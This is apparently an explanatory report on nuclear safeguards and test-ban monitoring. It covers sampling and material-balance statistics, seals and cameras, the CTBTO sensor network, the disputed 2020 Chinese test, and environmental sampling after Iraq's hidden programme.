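| Low | 20% | 0.8 | 11 |

The chances are not quite independent, because inspectors don't check the same can twice. With 88 checks, 112 cans remain unchecked, and the exact probability that all four falsified cans are among them is

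112/200 × 111/199 × 110/198 × 109/197 ≈ 0.096

This is slightly below the accepted 10 per cent, so the simple rule errs a little on the side of caution.

Repeated inspections raise the 20 per cent chance of picking an empty can. If the four cans stayed empty and inspectors drew a new random sample each month, they would have a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one within a year. However, this would be far too slow for plutonium, where the goal is to detect a loss within a month.

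The required number of checks depends mainly on how many significant quantities are in the store. If the same 400 kg were in 2,000 cans of 200 g each, the state would have to empty 40 of them. With ten times as many cans, inspectors would need only 24 more checks, or 112 in total, for a 90 per cent chance of finding an emptied one.

The reactor pool in the first section is harder to sample. Any two of its 820 assemblies together contain a significant quantity, so inspectors would need to check 561 for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of a diverted pair. Checking that many is practical only with a quick method, such as the viewing device.

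A state could take a little material from many cans instead of emptying whole cans. Each shortfall would then be harder to measure, but inspectors would be more likely to pick an affected can.

| How the state takes 8 kg | Cans affected | Checks for a 90% chance of picking one | Method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg from each can | 4 | 88 | Handheld detector |
| 500 g from each can | 16 | 27 | Neutron counter |
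| 50 g from each can | 160 | 3 | Laboratory analysis |

Inspectors can therefore use the slow, precise methods on far fewer cans. They might check 88 cans with the handheld detector, put 27 of those in the neutron counter and send samples from three of the 27 to a laboratory.

Real plans usually need more checks because instruments don't detect every falsified can. Suppose the neutron counter has a standard deviation of 5 per cent and inspectors question any can that reads at least 15 per cent below its declared content. They would detect a can with a quarter of its plutonium missing about 98 per cent of the time, but a can with a tenth missing only about 16 per cent of the time.

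The detection probability combines the chance of picking a falsified item with the chance of recognising it. If a method recognised a falsified can only half the time, 88 checks would give about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, instead of 90 per cent.

### Closing the balance

After the stocktaking, the operator and the inspectors can calculate how much material is missing from the accounts:

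Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the factory began the year with 390 kg of plutonium, received 2,000 kg and shipped 1,985 kg. It should have 405 kg left, but the cans contain 400 kg:

390 + 2,000 − 1,985 − 400 = 5 kg

A positive figure is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain. The figure should be zero at a reactor, where staff count whole assemblies. Inspectors at the factory have to decide whether measurement error could explain the 5 kg.

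Each of the four amounts has its own error. Let the standard deviations be 2 kg for the opening stock, 5 kg for the receipts, 4 kg for the shipments and 2 kg for the closing stock. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the whole balance is

√(2² + 5² + 4² + 2²) = 7 kg

A shortfall of 5 kg is therefore unremarkable. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they should raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 11.5 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger an alarm only about 31 per cent of the time.

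For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that the balance can detect with this confidence is therefore 3.29 standard deviations, which at this factory is about 23 kg, or almost three significant quantities.

Random errors partly cancel over many measurements, but a badly calibrated scale gives the same error every time. If the factory receives 2,000 kg a year and its receiving scale reads 0.1 per cent too high, the accounts will show an apparent loss of 2 kg a year, or 10 kg after five years. Repeating the measurement on the same scale won't reveal the error, so staff need to compare the scale with a known standard.

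The balance and the checks on individual cans detect different kinds of concealment. If a state removes powder but keeps honest records, hoping that the shortfall looks like measurement error, only the balance can reveal the removal. The state could instead keep the missing powder on the list so that the accounts balance, and inspectors could then discover the removal only by measuring the cans.

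Analysts therefore also calculate the balance using the inspectors' measurements. If the sampled cans contain on average 2 per cent less than the operator declared, that suggests a shortfall of about 8 kg across the whole store. They then have to decide whether errors in both sets of measurements could explain the difference.

### Why large plants are a problem

The IAEA publishes the error it expects when each type of plant closes its material balance. The figures date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience. The last column below shows the loss, calculated from these figures, that would have a 95 per cent chance of triggering an alarm at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

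| Type of plant | Expected error | Detectable loss per 1,000 kg of material |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 7 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 10 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 16 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 33 kg |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 132 kg |
| Waste storage | 25% | 823 kg |

The smallest detectable loss grows with the amount of material a plant handles, but a significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a total error of 1 per cent gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. A loss would have to reach 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected, and that is about 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

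Large uranium plants have the same difficulty, although their material is less useful for a bomb. If a factory processes 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5 per cent enrichment, with an error of 0.3 per cent, the smallest detectable loss is about 10 tonnes. That uranium contains roughly 440 kg of uranium-235, or almost six significant quantities.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group. He calculated that inspectors using the balance at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant then planned in Japan, could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg. His figure is lower than 263 kg because he assumed a slightly smaller flow of plutonium. Miller thought inspectors should have to meet the IAEA's detection goals, to keep safeguards credible and to push states to guard against theft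 by plant staff.

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Lyman (2005) returned to Miller's argument 15 years later. Lyman, who worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American campaign group, pointed out that the IAEA had once used a separate accounting target based on what the measurements could achieve. The agency left this target out of its 1991 inspection criteria, and Lyman suspected that dropping it helped to hide how poor the results were.

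Lyman also thought the IAEA should accept more false alarms to catch more thefts. But this would make little difference at a plant with an 80 kg standard deviation. Even if inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in five, a loss would have to reach about 199 kg for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. For inspectors to detect a loss of 8 kg at the original false-alarm rate, the plant would have to reduce its total error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

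### Discrepancies at real plants

At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder began building up inside the sealed workstations soon after the plant opened in 1988. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the trapped powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg for 69 kg of powder, so the measurement could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

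The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the workstations and recover the powder. According to Lyman, the operator did not agree to shut down the plant and do this until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. The powder had probably been in the equipment all along, but showing this took years.

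In 2003 Japan disclosed that, since 1977, its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the spent fuel it received. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casing of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.

Decay is easy to calculate if the original isotopes are known, but waste is hard to measure. If the liquid waste figure had the 25 per cent error that the IAEA expects at waste stores, the error for that waste alone was more than 25 kg. Lyman doubted that the operator could justify such precise figures. The discrepancy shows how the uncertainty in a plant's accounts can gradually grow to the amount of material needed for several bombs, but it is not evidence of theft.

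### How inspectors try to detect smaller losses

Better measurements help but are not enough. Even if the 8-tonne plant reduced its total error to 0.3 per cent, the detectable loss would be about 79 kg, or nearly ten significant quantities. Supporters of safeguards at these plants therefore also rely on other methods.

**Balancing the accounts more often** can reveal sudden losses. With near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date accounts and estimates how much plutonium is in each piece of equipment without stopping the plant. Much of the plutonium is in tanks, where staff can calculate the amount from the volume and concentration of the liquid.

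Suppose the 8-tonne plant runs 50 weeks a year and closes a balance every week. About 160 kg passes through in a week, so a 1 per cent error is 1.6 kg. If staff can measure the plutonium inside the plant to within 2 kg at the start and end of the week, the standard deviation of the weekly balance is about 3.2 kg. Inspectors could then set the alarm to give about one false alarm in 20 years and still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 15 kg in one week. That loss is still almost two significant quantities, but much less than 263 kg.

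A thief could take 160 g a week and have 8 kg by the end of the year. Analysts can look for a trend across the weekly results, which helps if the errors are random. In this example, adding up the year's results would reduce the detectable loss to about 38 kg. But if the instruments have the same 1 per cent bias every week, the errors don't cancel and the yearly uncertainty is again about 80 kg.

**Process monitoring** looks for unusual movements of material. Instruments record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank, and analysts compare the records with the operations the staff declared. If the level in one tank falls without a matching rise in the next, someone has to explain where the liquid went.

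This works best where the plutonium is dilute. Near the start of the process, 8 kg of plutonium might be in about 3,500 litres of liquid, which would be hard to remove unnoticed. At the end, the concentration might be 250 g a litre, so a thief would need to take only 32 litres. Tank readings alone also cannot show how much plutonium the liquid contains, and inspectors must be sure that the operator has not tampered with the instruments.

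**Resident inspectors** can watch important operations and take samples as tanks fill or empty. The IAEA's agreements allow enough inspection for inspectors to be present continuously at plants with large amounts of plutonium, but much of the process takes place behind thick shielding. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, may also make nuclear material harder to access for verification.

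An accident at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, showed how such a system could fail. In 2001 the operator, BNFL, and European Union inspectors described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A pipe later began leaking and released 83,400 litres of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to confirm the cause. BNFL's review stated that the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

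The accounts gave the first warning, at a time when several safety instruments were not working properly. But the delay was far longer than any of the IAEA's timeliness goals for plutonium. Nobody was trying to hide the leak, whereas a state stealing plutonium could falsify records or take the material from a place where measurements were poor.

Lyman concluded that countries should not operate such plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that they would detect a significant diversion in time. Supporters reply that the annual balance is only one safeguard, and that anyone diverting material would also have to get past the tank instruments and the resident inspectors. This is a reasonable objection to judging the whole system by the 263 kg figure. But the probability of detection is much harder to calculate for this combination than for a random sample of cans, because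 it depends on how the state might try to defeat each measure.

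## Monitoring without inspectors present: seals, cameras and the nuclear-test sensor network

When inspectors measure a can of plutonium, they learn what it contains that day. To rely on that measurement six months later, the IAEA needs continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record from seals, cameras and other instruments showing that nobody has opened, moved, altered or swapped an item since inspectors last verified it. As long as the record has no gaps, inspectors can check the can quickly and spend their time elsewhere, but if there is a gap, they have to measure the can again.

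The IAEA calls these methods containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, lids and seals around the material, and surveillance means the instruments that record what happens near it. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of IAEA cameras rose slightly from 1,378 to nearly 1,400, while the number of seals the agency verified per year fell from 27,900 to just over 24,000.

Some instruments send their data to Vienna or a regional office over a secure link. The IAEA counted 148 facilities with this remote data transmission in 2021 and 159 in 2022. Inspectors don't have to collect the data in person, and staff can spot a failing camera before the next visit. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA recorded fewer than one failure per thousand uses of its cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors.

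### Seals

A seal can show that someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. The agency's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through the lid. Staff photograph the scratches inside the cap before sending it out. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Anyone who cut the wire and fitted a new cap would have to copy the scratches exactly. The agency is gradually replacing this seal with one that inspectors can check on the spot.

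An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time whenever someone opens or closes the loop. Inspectors can compare these times with the work the operator reported. The newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

"Asymmetric" means that the seal authenticates its data with two different keys. It digitally signs each record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to forge one. If someone changes even one digit of a record, the signature no longer matches. Such equipment usually also has a sensor that erases the secret key if someone opens the casing.

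An intact seal shows only that the loop stayed closed. Someone might have cut into the side of the container, so inspectors examine the container too. They can map the surface of some containers with a laser and look for changes since an earlier scan. Inspectors used this system on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

### Cameras, radiation detectors and enrichment monitors

A surveillance camera takes pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove anything important. If moving a cask out of a reactor hall takes at least an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes should record the move about six times. The camera signs each picture digitally, and a sealed housing protects the electronics. The pictures are numbered, so a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence.

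The signature shows that the picture came from the agency's camera and that nobody altered it afterwards, but someone could still have put a photograph in front of the lens or turned off the lights. Inspectors therefore look for sudden changes in the view, and at important places they use a second camera or a different type of instrument.

Radiation detectors count fuel as it moves. Some reactors refuel while running, so inspectors have no convenient time to look into the core. A detector beside the fuel's exit route records a burst of radiation whenever a spent bundle passes. With two detectors along the route, the order of the bursts shows which way the bundle went. Shielding a detector would lower its normal background reading, which analysts would notice.

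The cable between a detector and a recording cabinet several metres away may be easier to attack. If the detector sends an unsigned signal, someone could cut into the cable and feed in a false one, which the cabinet would then sign as genuine. Engineers can reduce this risk by putting the signing electronics inside the detector and running the cable through a sealed pipe.

An online enrichment monitor measures uranium gas as it flows through a pipe at an enrichment plant. A detector counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and other sensors measure the gas pressure and temperature to work out how much uranium is in the pipe. Over the range where the gas behaves ideally,

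enrichment = *k* × (*R* − *B*) × *T* / *P*

where *R* is the gamma-ray count rate, *B* is the background from sources such as uranium stuck to the pipe wall, *T* is the absolute temperature and *P* is the pressure. Staff find the constant *k* by measuring gas of known enrichment.

Suppose gas at 4 per cent enrichment gives 200 counts a second above background. If the rate rises to 400, the enrichment has doubled to 8 per cent if the temperature and pressure are unchanged, but is still 4 per cent if only the pressure has doubled. An operator who could falsify the pressure reading could therefore hide higher enrichment, so the agency has to protect the pressure sensor as well as the radiation detector.

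When any of these records breaks, inspectors have to find out what changed during the gap.

| What failed | What inspectors no longer know | What they measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on a can of plutonium | Whether someone removed or replaced the contents | The can's weight and radiation, and sometimes a laboratory sample |
| Camera over a spent fuel pool | Whether any assemblies left | The number of assemblies, with a check for dummies |
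| Detector on a fuel route | How many bundles passed | The fuel in the core and the pool, compared with the operator's records |
| Enrichment monitor | How highly the plant enriched the gas | The gas in the pipes and the cylinders filled since the last good reading |

When inspectors return after a gap in monitoring, new measurements give them a new baseline but may not reveal what happened during the gap. An enrichment plant could have made highly enriched uranium and moved it elsewhere. This is one reason the agency said in February 2026 that its loss of continuity of knowledge in Iran needed attention "with the utmost urgency", as quoted in The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

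### Following spent fuel into dry storage

Reactor pools eventually fill up, so operators move older fuel into heavy casks that can stand in a hall or a yard for decades. A typical cask might hold 32 assemblies with 4 to 5 kg of plutonium each, for a total of 128 to 160 kg, or 16 to 20 significant quantities. The thick walls that protect people from radiation also make the fuel hard to measure from outside.

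Inspectors therefore check the assemblies carefully before the operator loads them. For this work, the IAEA has approved a robot that moves across the pool and detects the glow of spent fuel. It can find assemblies missing only some of their fuel, and it reduces the time staff spend near the radiation.

Cameras then record the loading. Staff lift the cask out of the pool, drain it, dry the inside and close the lid, which can take days. Until inspectors can attach seals, the agency must rely on the cameras, and sometimes radiation detectors, for an unbroken record. At the storage site, the agency can seal each cask or use a laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a protected area. By the end of 2024, it had laser curtains at five facilities in four states.

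If a seal breaks in the store, inspectors can measure the radiation around the closed cask and compare it with earlier readings. This might reveal a large change, but it can't reliably confirm that all 32 assemblies are still there. For a definite answer, the operator might have to return the cask to a pool and open it, which is expensive and exposes workers to radiation. Some stores no longer have a pool nearby.

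To avoid this, the agency often uses two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing during a year and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. A fire or a long power cut could disable both, so the real risk is higher. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved such an arrangement for a dry store in Brazil.

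In Ukraine, three nuclear power plants resumed sending spent fuel to a central dry store at Chornobyl after the war stopped the transfers in 2022. Inspectors can't always travel to the site safely, so the agency relies on unattended instruments there that send their data out of the country.

Finland is building a deep repository to bury spent nuclear fuel permanently. Once workers have filled and closed the tunnels, inspectors won't be able to measure the fuel again. Inspectors have to raise any doubts about a fuel assembly before it is buried, so the IAEA and the European Commission are developing software to review the instrument data almost as soon as it arrives.

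### What the instruments still can't do

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists the technical improvements the agency wants outside help with. Seventeen are top priorities, and several concern material that moves.

The agency wants to track the location of transport casks securely without sending an inspector along. A seal can show on arrival that nobody opened a cask, but it doesn't show where the cask went on the way. A tracker would need its own power and a reliable signal, and it would have to resist false satellite navigation signals. States may also worry that live location data could help someone attack the shipment.

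Floating and mobile reactors make the same problem harder. Russia has had a floating nuclear power station in the Arctic since 2019. A future model might receive its fuel in one country, run for years in another and return with the spent fuel still inside. Inspectors in the second country might never see the core. Cameras and seals would have to work at sea, and two or more states would have to give the IAEA matching accounts of the fuel. The agency has started a project called SGMove to develop instruments that report the location and condition of nuclear material throughout such a journey.

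The agency also wants cameras that work in harsh climates and surveillance that doesn't depend on visible light. These could help in dark halls or in outdoor yards with fog and snow. It also wants to detect highly enriched uranium in real time at plants that declare only low enriched uranium, though this item is outside the top 17 on its list. Existing monitors help, but the agency evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

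Artificial intelligence is a priority for the IAEA because its cameras take far more pictures than people can examine closely. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes takes 52,560 a year, so 1,400 such cameras would take about 74 million. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software greatly reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing pictures.

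Suppose a camera takes 50,000 pictures and 200 of them show a cask. If the software flags all 200 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, an inspector has about 700 pictures to check. Most of those are false alarms, but the inspector can skip more than 49,000 others. The greater danger is that the software misses an unusual container that was not in its training pictures, because an inspector might never look at those frames. Someone planning a diversion could also disguise a cask to fool the software.

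### A network that needs no declaration

Seals and cameras work at places the agency already knows about, but the International Monitoring System, which the CTBTO runs to look for nuclear explosions, has to cover the whole planet. Its sensors pick up vibrations, sound and radioactive material that an explosion sends far beyond the test site. Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 had been certified by February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026).

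| Technology | Planned stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground, mainly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound from explosions in or near the sea |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

The other 16 facilities are laboratories that analyse samples from the radionuclide stations. Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound can cross an ocean with little loss. Infrasound takes almost an hour to travel 1,000 km, compared with about two minutes for the fastest seismic waves.

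Host countries usually operate the stations on their territory. The stations sign their data digitally so that the host can't alter it unnoticed, but the host can still switch a station off. In August 2019, two Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting soon after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site. No state can switch off the whole network, so stations in other countries provide some protection.

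### Locating an explosion and ruling out an earthquake

An underground explosion sends out compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, and slower shear waves, which move it from side to side. The gap between their arrivals shows how far away the source is:

distance = *t* / (1/*v*ₛ − 1/*v*ₚ)

where *t* is the gap in seconds, *v*ₛ is the speed of the shear waves and *v*ₚ is the speed of the compressional waves. With speeds of 4.5 and 8 km a second, a gap of 75 seconds means a distance of about 770 km.

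The distance from one station places the source somewhere on a circle around that station, and circles from three stations should meet near the source. In practice, analysts adjust the location and time in a computer model until the predicted arrivals match the recordings as closely as possible. Many stations are clusters of seismometers, so analysts can also estimate the direction the waves came from.

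Many earthquakes start tens of kilometres underground, where nobody could set off a bomb, so analysts can rule them out as nuclear tests from their depth. For shallow events, they compare the types of seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, which generally produces stronger shear and surface waves.

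This works well for larger events. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's former nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of past nuclear tests.

Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large charge of ordinary explosives produces similar ones. Proof has to come from radioactive material made in the blast. Most particles from an underground test stay in the rock, but xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything and can escape through cracks. The stations collect air, separate the xenon and look for four radioactive forms of it. Analysts then use weather records to calculate where the air came from.

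Nuclear reactors and medical-isotope factories also release radioactive xenon. The proportions of the different xenon isotopes help analysts tell these sources from a bomb, but the isotopes decay at different rates, so the source becomes harder to identify the longer the gas takes to reach a station. Xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours and is practically gone within a week or two. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, and 16 per cent of it remains after two weeks.

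### North Korea's tests

North Korea has carried out six known nuclear tests. The yields below are approximate because the estimates depend on the depth of the explosion and the type of rock.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Xenon linked to the test by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Less than 1 | After about two weeks, in Canada |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2 to 5 | None |
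| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6 to 16 | After 55 days, in Japan |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 7 to 16 | No firm link |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 10 to 25 | No firm link |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100 to 250 | No firm link |

The 2006 test was a useful trial because the network was only a little over half built and the explosion was small. Even so, 22 seismic stations recorded it, including one in Bolivia, and governments received a first estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours. The xenon took two weeks to reach a station at Yellowknife, more than 7,000 km away.

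Less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 from the 2013 test would have remained after 55 days. The gas probably stayed underground for weeks before escaping, perhaps when workers opened a tunnel. The other tests may have leaked too little gas, or the wind may have carried it away from the stations. Governments still had little doubt that the tests were nuclear, because North Korea announced them and a chemical explosion of the same size would have needed thousands of tonnes of explosives.

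### Very small and muffled tests

The CTBTO says its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A state could try to hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) describes a version of this method in which the bomb also sits inside a containment vessel.

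The strongest muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40, according to a 2012 US National Academies report cited in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In theory, a 10-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 20 would look like a 500-tonne test.

Digging the cavity would be very difficult. The record is a 1966 American test of about 0.38 kilotons in a cavity roughly 34 metres across. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity about 100 metres across. The state would have to remove the rock without satellites detecting it, keep the roof from collapsing and prevent any xenon from leaking.

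At known test sites, the network may detect much smaller explosions. Analysts can search new data for a match to the recording of an old test, even when background noise nearly hides the new signal. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimated that this method could reveal tests of a few tonnes or less. But it is harder to show what caused a weak signal than to find it, as a dispute over China in 2026 demonstrated.

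### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling tests to hide them. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

The same day, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this result. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese foreign policy institute, quotes both statements. The two are compatible because the network can record events too weak for analysts to identify.

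Floyd said both events were far below the 500-tonne level and that "with this data alone" the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. A US official put the magnitude at 2.75. Ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake and tsunami group in California. The weakest of those tests produced seismic waves about 140 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

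A common formula for explosions in hard rock gives a rough idea of what a magnitude of 2.75 could mean:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT for an ordinary underground explosion. If a cavity in hard rock had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. These figures are uncertain because the formula comes from much larger explosions. The signal could fit a muffled test, but a small earthquake could also have produced it.

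Independent seismologists could not determine whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they often are in an explosion. It warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. Station PS23 in Kazakhstan, more than 700 km from Lop Nur, recorded the signal. Dando, a specialist interviewed by NPR (2026), saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and thought a natural cause was still possible.

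*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) compares data from that day with recordings of earlier events in the region. It gives three possible reasons why the CTBTO had reported no nuclear test: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no explosion.

### Why inspectors couldn't go and look

In this kind of dispute, any member of the test-ban treaty could ask for an on-site inspection. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 would have to vote in favour. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for weeks. They would listen for small aftershocks, measure radiation and collect gas from the soil. If necessary, they could ask to drill into the suspected explosion site.

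Until the treaty enters into force, there is no Executive Council to approve an inspection, and no state has to admit inspectors. The commission that runs the monitoring network has trained people and held field exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014, but it has no right to enter a test site. China could have invited foreign experts to Lop Nur, but they would have had only the access it chose to give.

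An inspection might also have been difficult. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart, and the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 km in any direction. The estimated positions are uncertain, so a single inspection might have missed the right place.

The accusation also came more than five years after the event. Inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so, like the xenon, it would have disappeared long before 2026. Longer-lived traces might have remained deep underground, but inspectors would have needed to know where to drill.

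## Searching for undeclared nuclear activity

A secret enrichment plant produces far less detectable evidence than a nuclear explosion, and from outside it can look like a warehouse. To find one, the IAEA first has to work out where to look. Before 1991, it put nearly all its effort into checking declared material.

### Iraq's hidden programme

In the years before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these made up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors always found the declared fuel in place, but they had no routine access to the buildings elsewhere on the site where Iraqi scientists were doing research for a nuclear weapon.

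After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and authorised the IAEA to inspect any suspected site. Iraq at first denied having any weapon-usable material. The first team arrived in May 1991 and soon located most of the declared material, including fuel that Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. In other parts of Tuwaitha, someone had wrecked buildings further after the air raids, burned records and scattered debris to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need.

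Specialists who had worked on the American bomb programme in the Second World War studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. In that programme they had used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had long ago abandoned the method, so few people expected another country to revive it. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the inspectors left.

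The second team followed the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets, to a military camp. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived without warning at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts.

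On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three ways of enriching uranium. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium (about 40 significant quantities), some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. In September inspectors acting on intelligence found papers on bomb design in central Baghdad. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days because they refused to give the papers back.

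Even this search did not uncover everything. Inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years with almost unlimited access when Hussein Kamel, a general who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled the country in August 1995. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq released much of what it had concealed about its centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb only after he left.

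In response, the IAEA's Board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could use special inspections to look for undeclared material. In 1995, two years before the Additional Protocol, it approved environmental sampling as a regular tool. Inspectors now had to look for signs of undeclared activity across the whole state, as well as check declared material.

### From a wipe to a single particle

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the particles to learn what materials people handled there. Work with uranium or plutonium scatters particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle in cracks and ventilation ducts, are very hard to clean away and can last for many years. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA sampled three undeclared places in Iran while investigating work from before 2003, and all three had traces of processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's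 *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. An inspector opens a kit that laboratory staff packed in a clean room, puts on fresh gloves and rubs a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square.
2. The inspector seals the cloth in two bags. An unused cloth from the same kit serves as a control, because any uranium on it must have come from the kit or the handling.
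3. At the agency's laboratory near Vienna, staff replace the country's name with a code, check the cloth for radiation and send it to specialised laboratories.
4. Laboratory staff suck the particles onto a small disc and search it for uranium or plutonium.
5. A mass spectrometer fires a narrow beam of ions at a particle, knocks atoms loose and sorts them by mass. Counting the atoms of each mass gives the isotope ratios.

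Laboratories can also dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average enrichment of its uranium, but this can hide a single highly enriched particle. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 equal-sized particles of natural uranium, with 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and one more of the same size enriched to 90 per cent. The average is about 0.8 per cent, which looks almost natural. Measuring the particles one by one would reveal the enriched one.

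Even a particle this small has enough atoms for an accurate result. It contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, of which about 70 million are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural. An instrument that counts only one atom in a hundred would count about 700,000 uranium-235 atoms, with a random error of about 0.1 per cent.

| Isotopes compared | What the ratio can indicate |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 and uranium-238 | How highly someone enriched the uranium |
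| Uranium-236 and uranium-238 | Whether some of the uranium has been in a reactor, since uranium-236 hardly exists in nature |
| Plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 | Whether the fuel stayed in the reactor only briefly, as it would to make weapon-grade plutonium |
| Americium-241 and plutonium-241 | How long ago someone chemically separated the plutonium |

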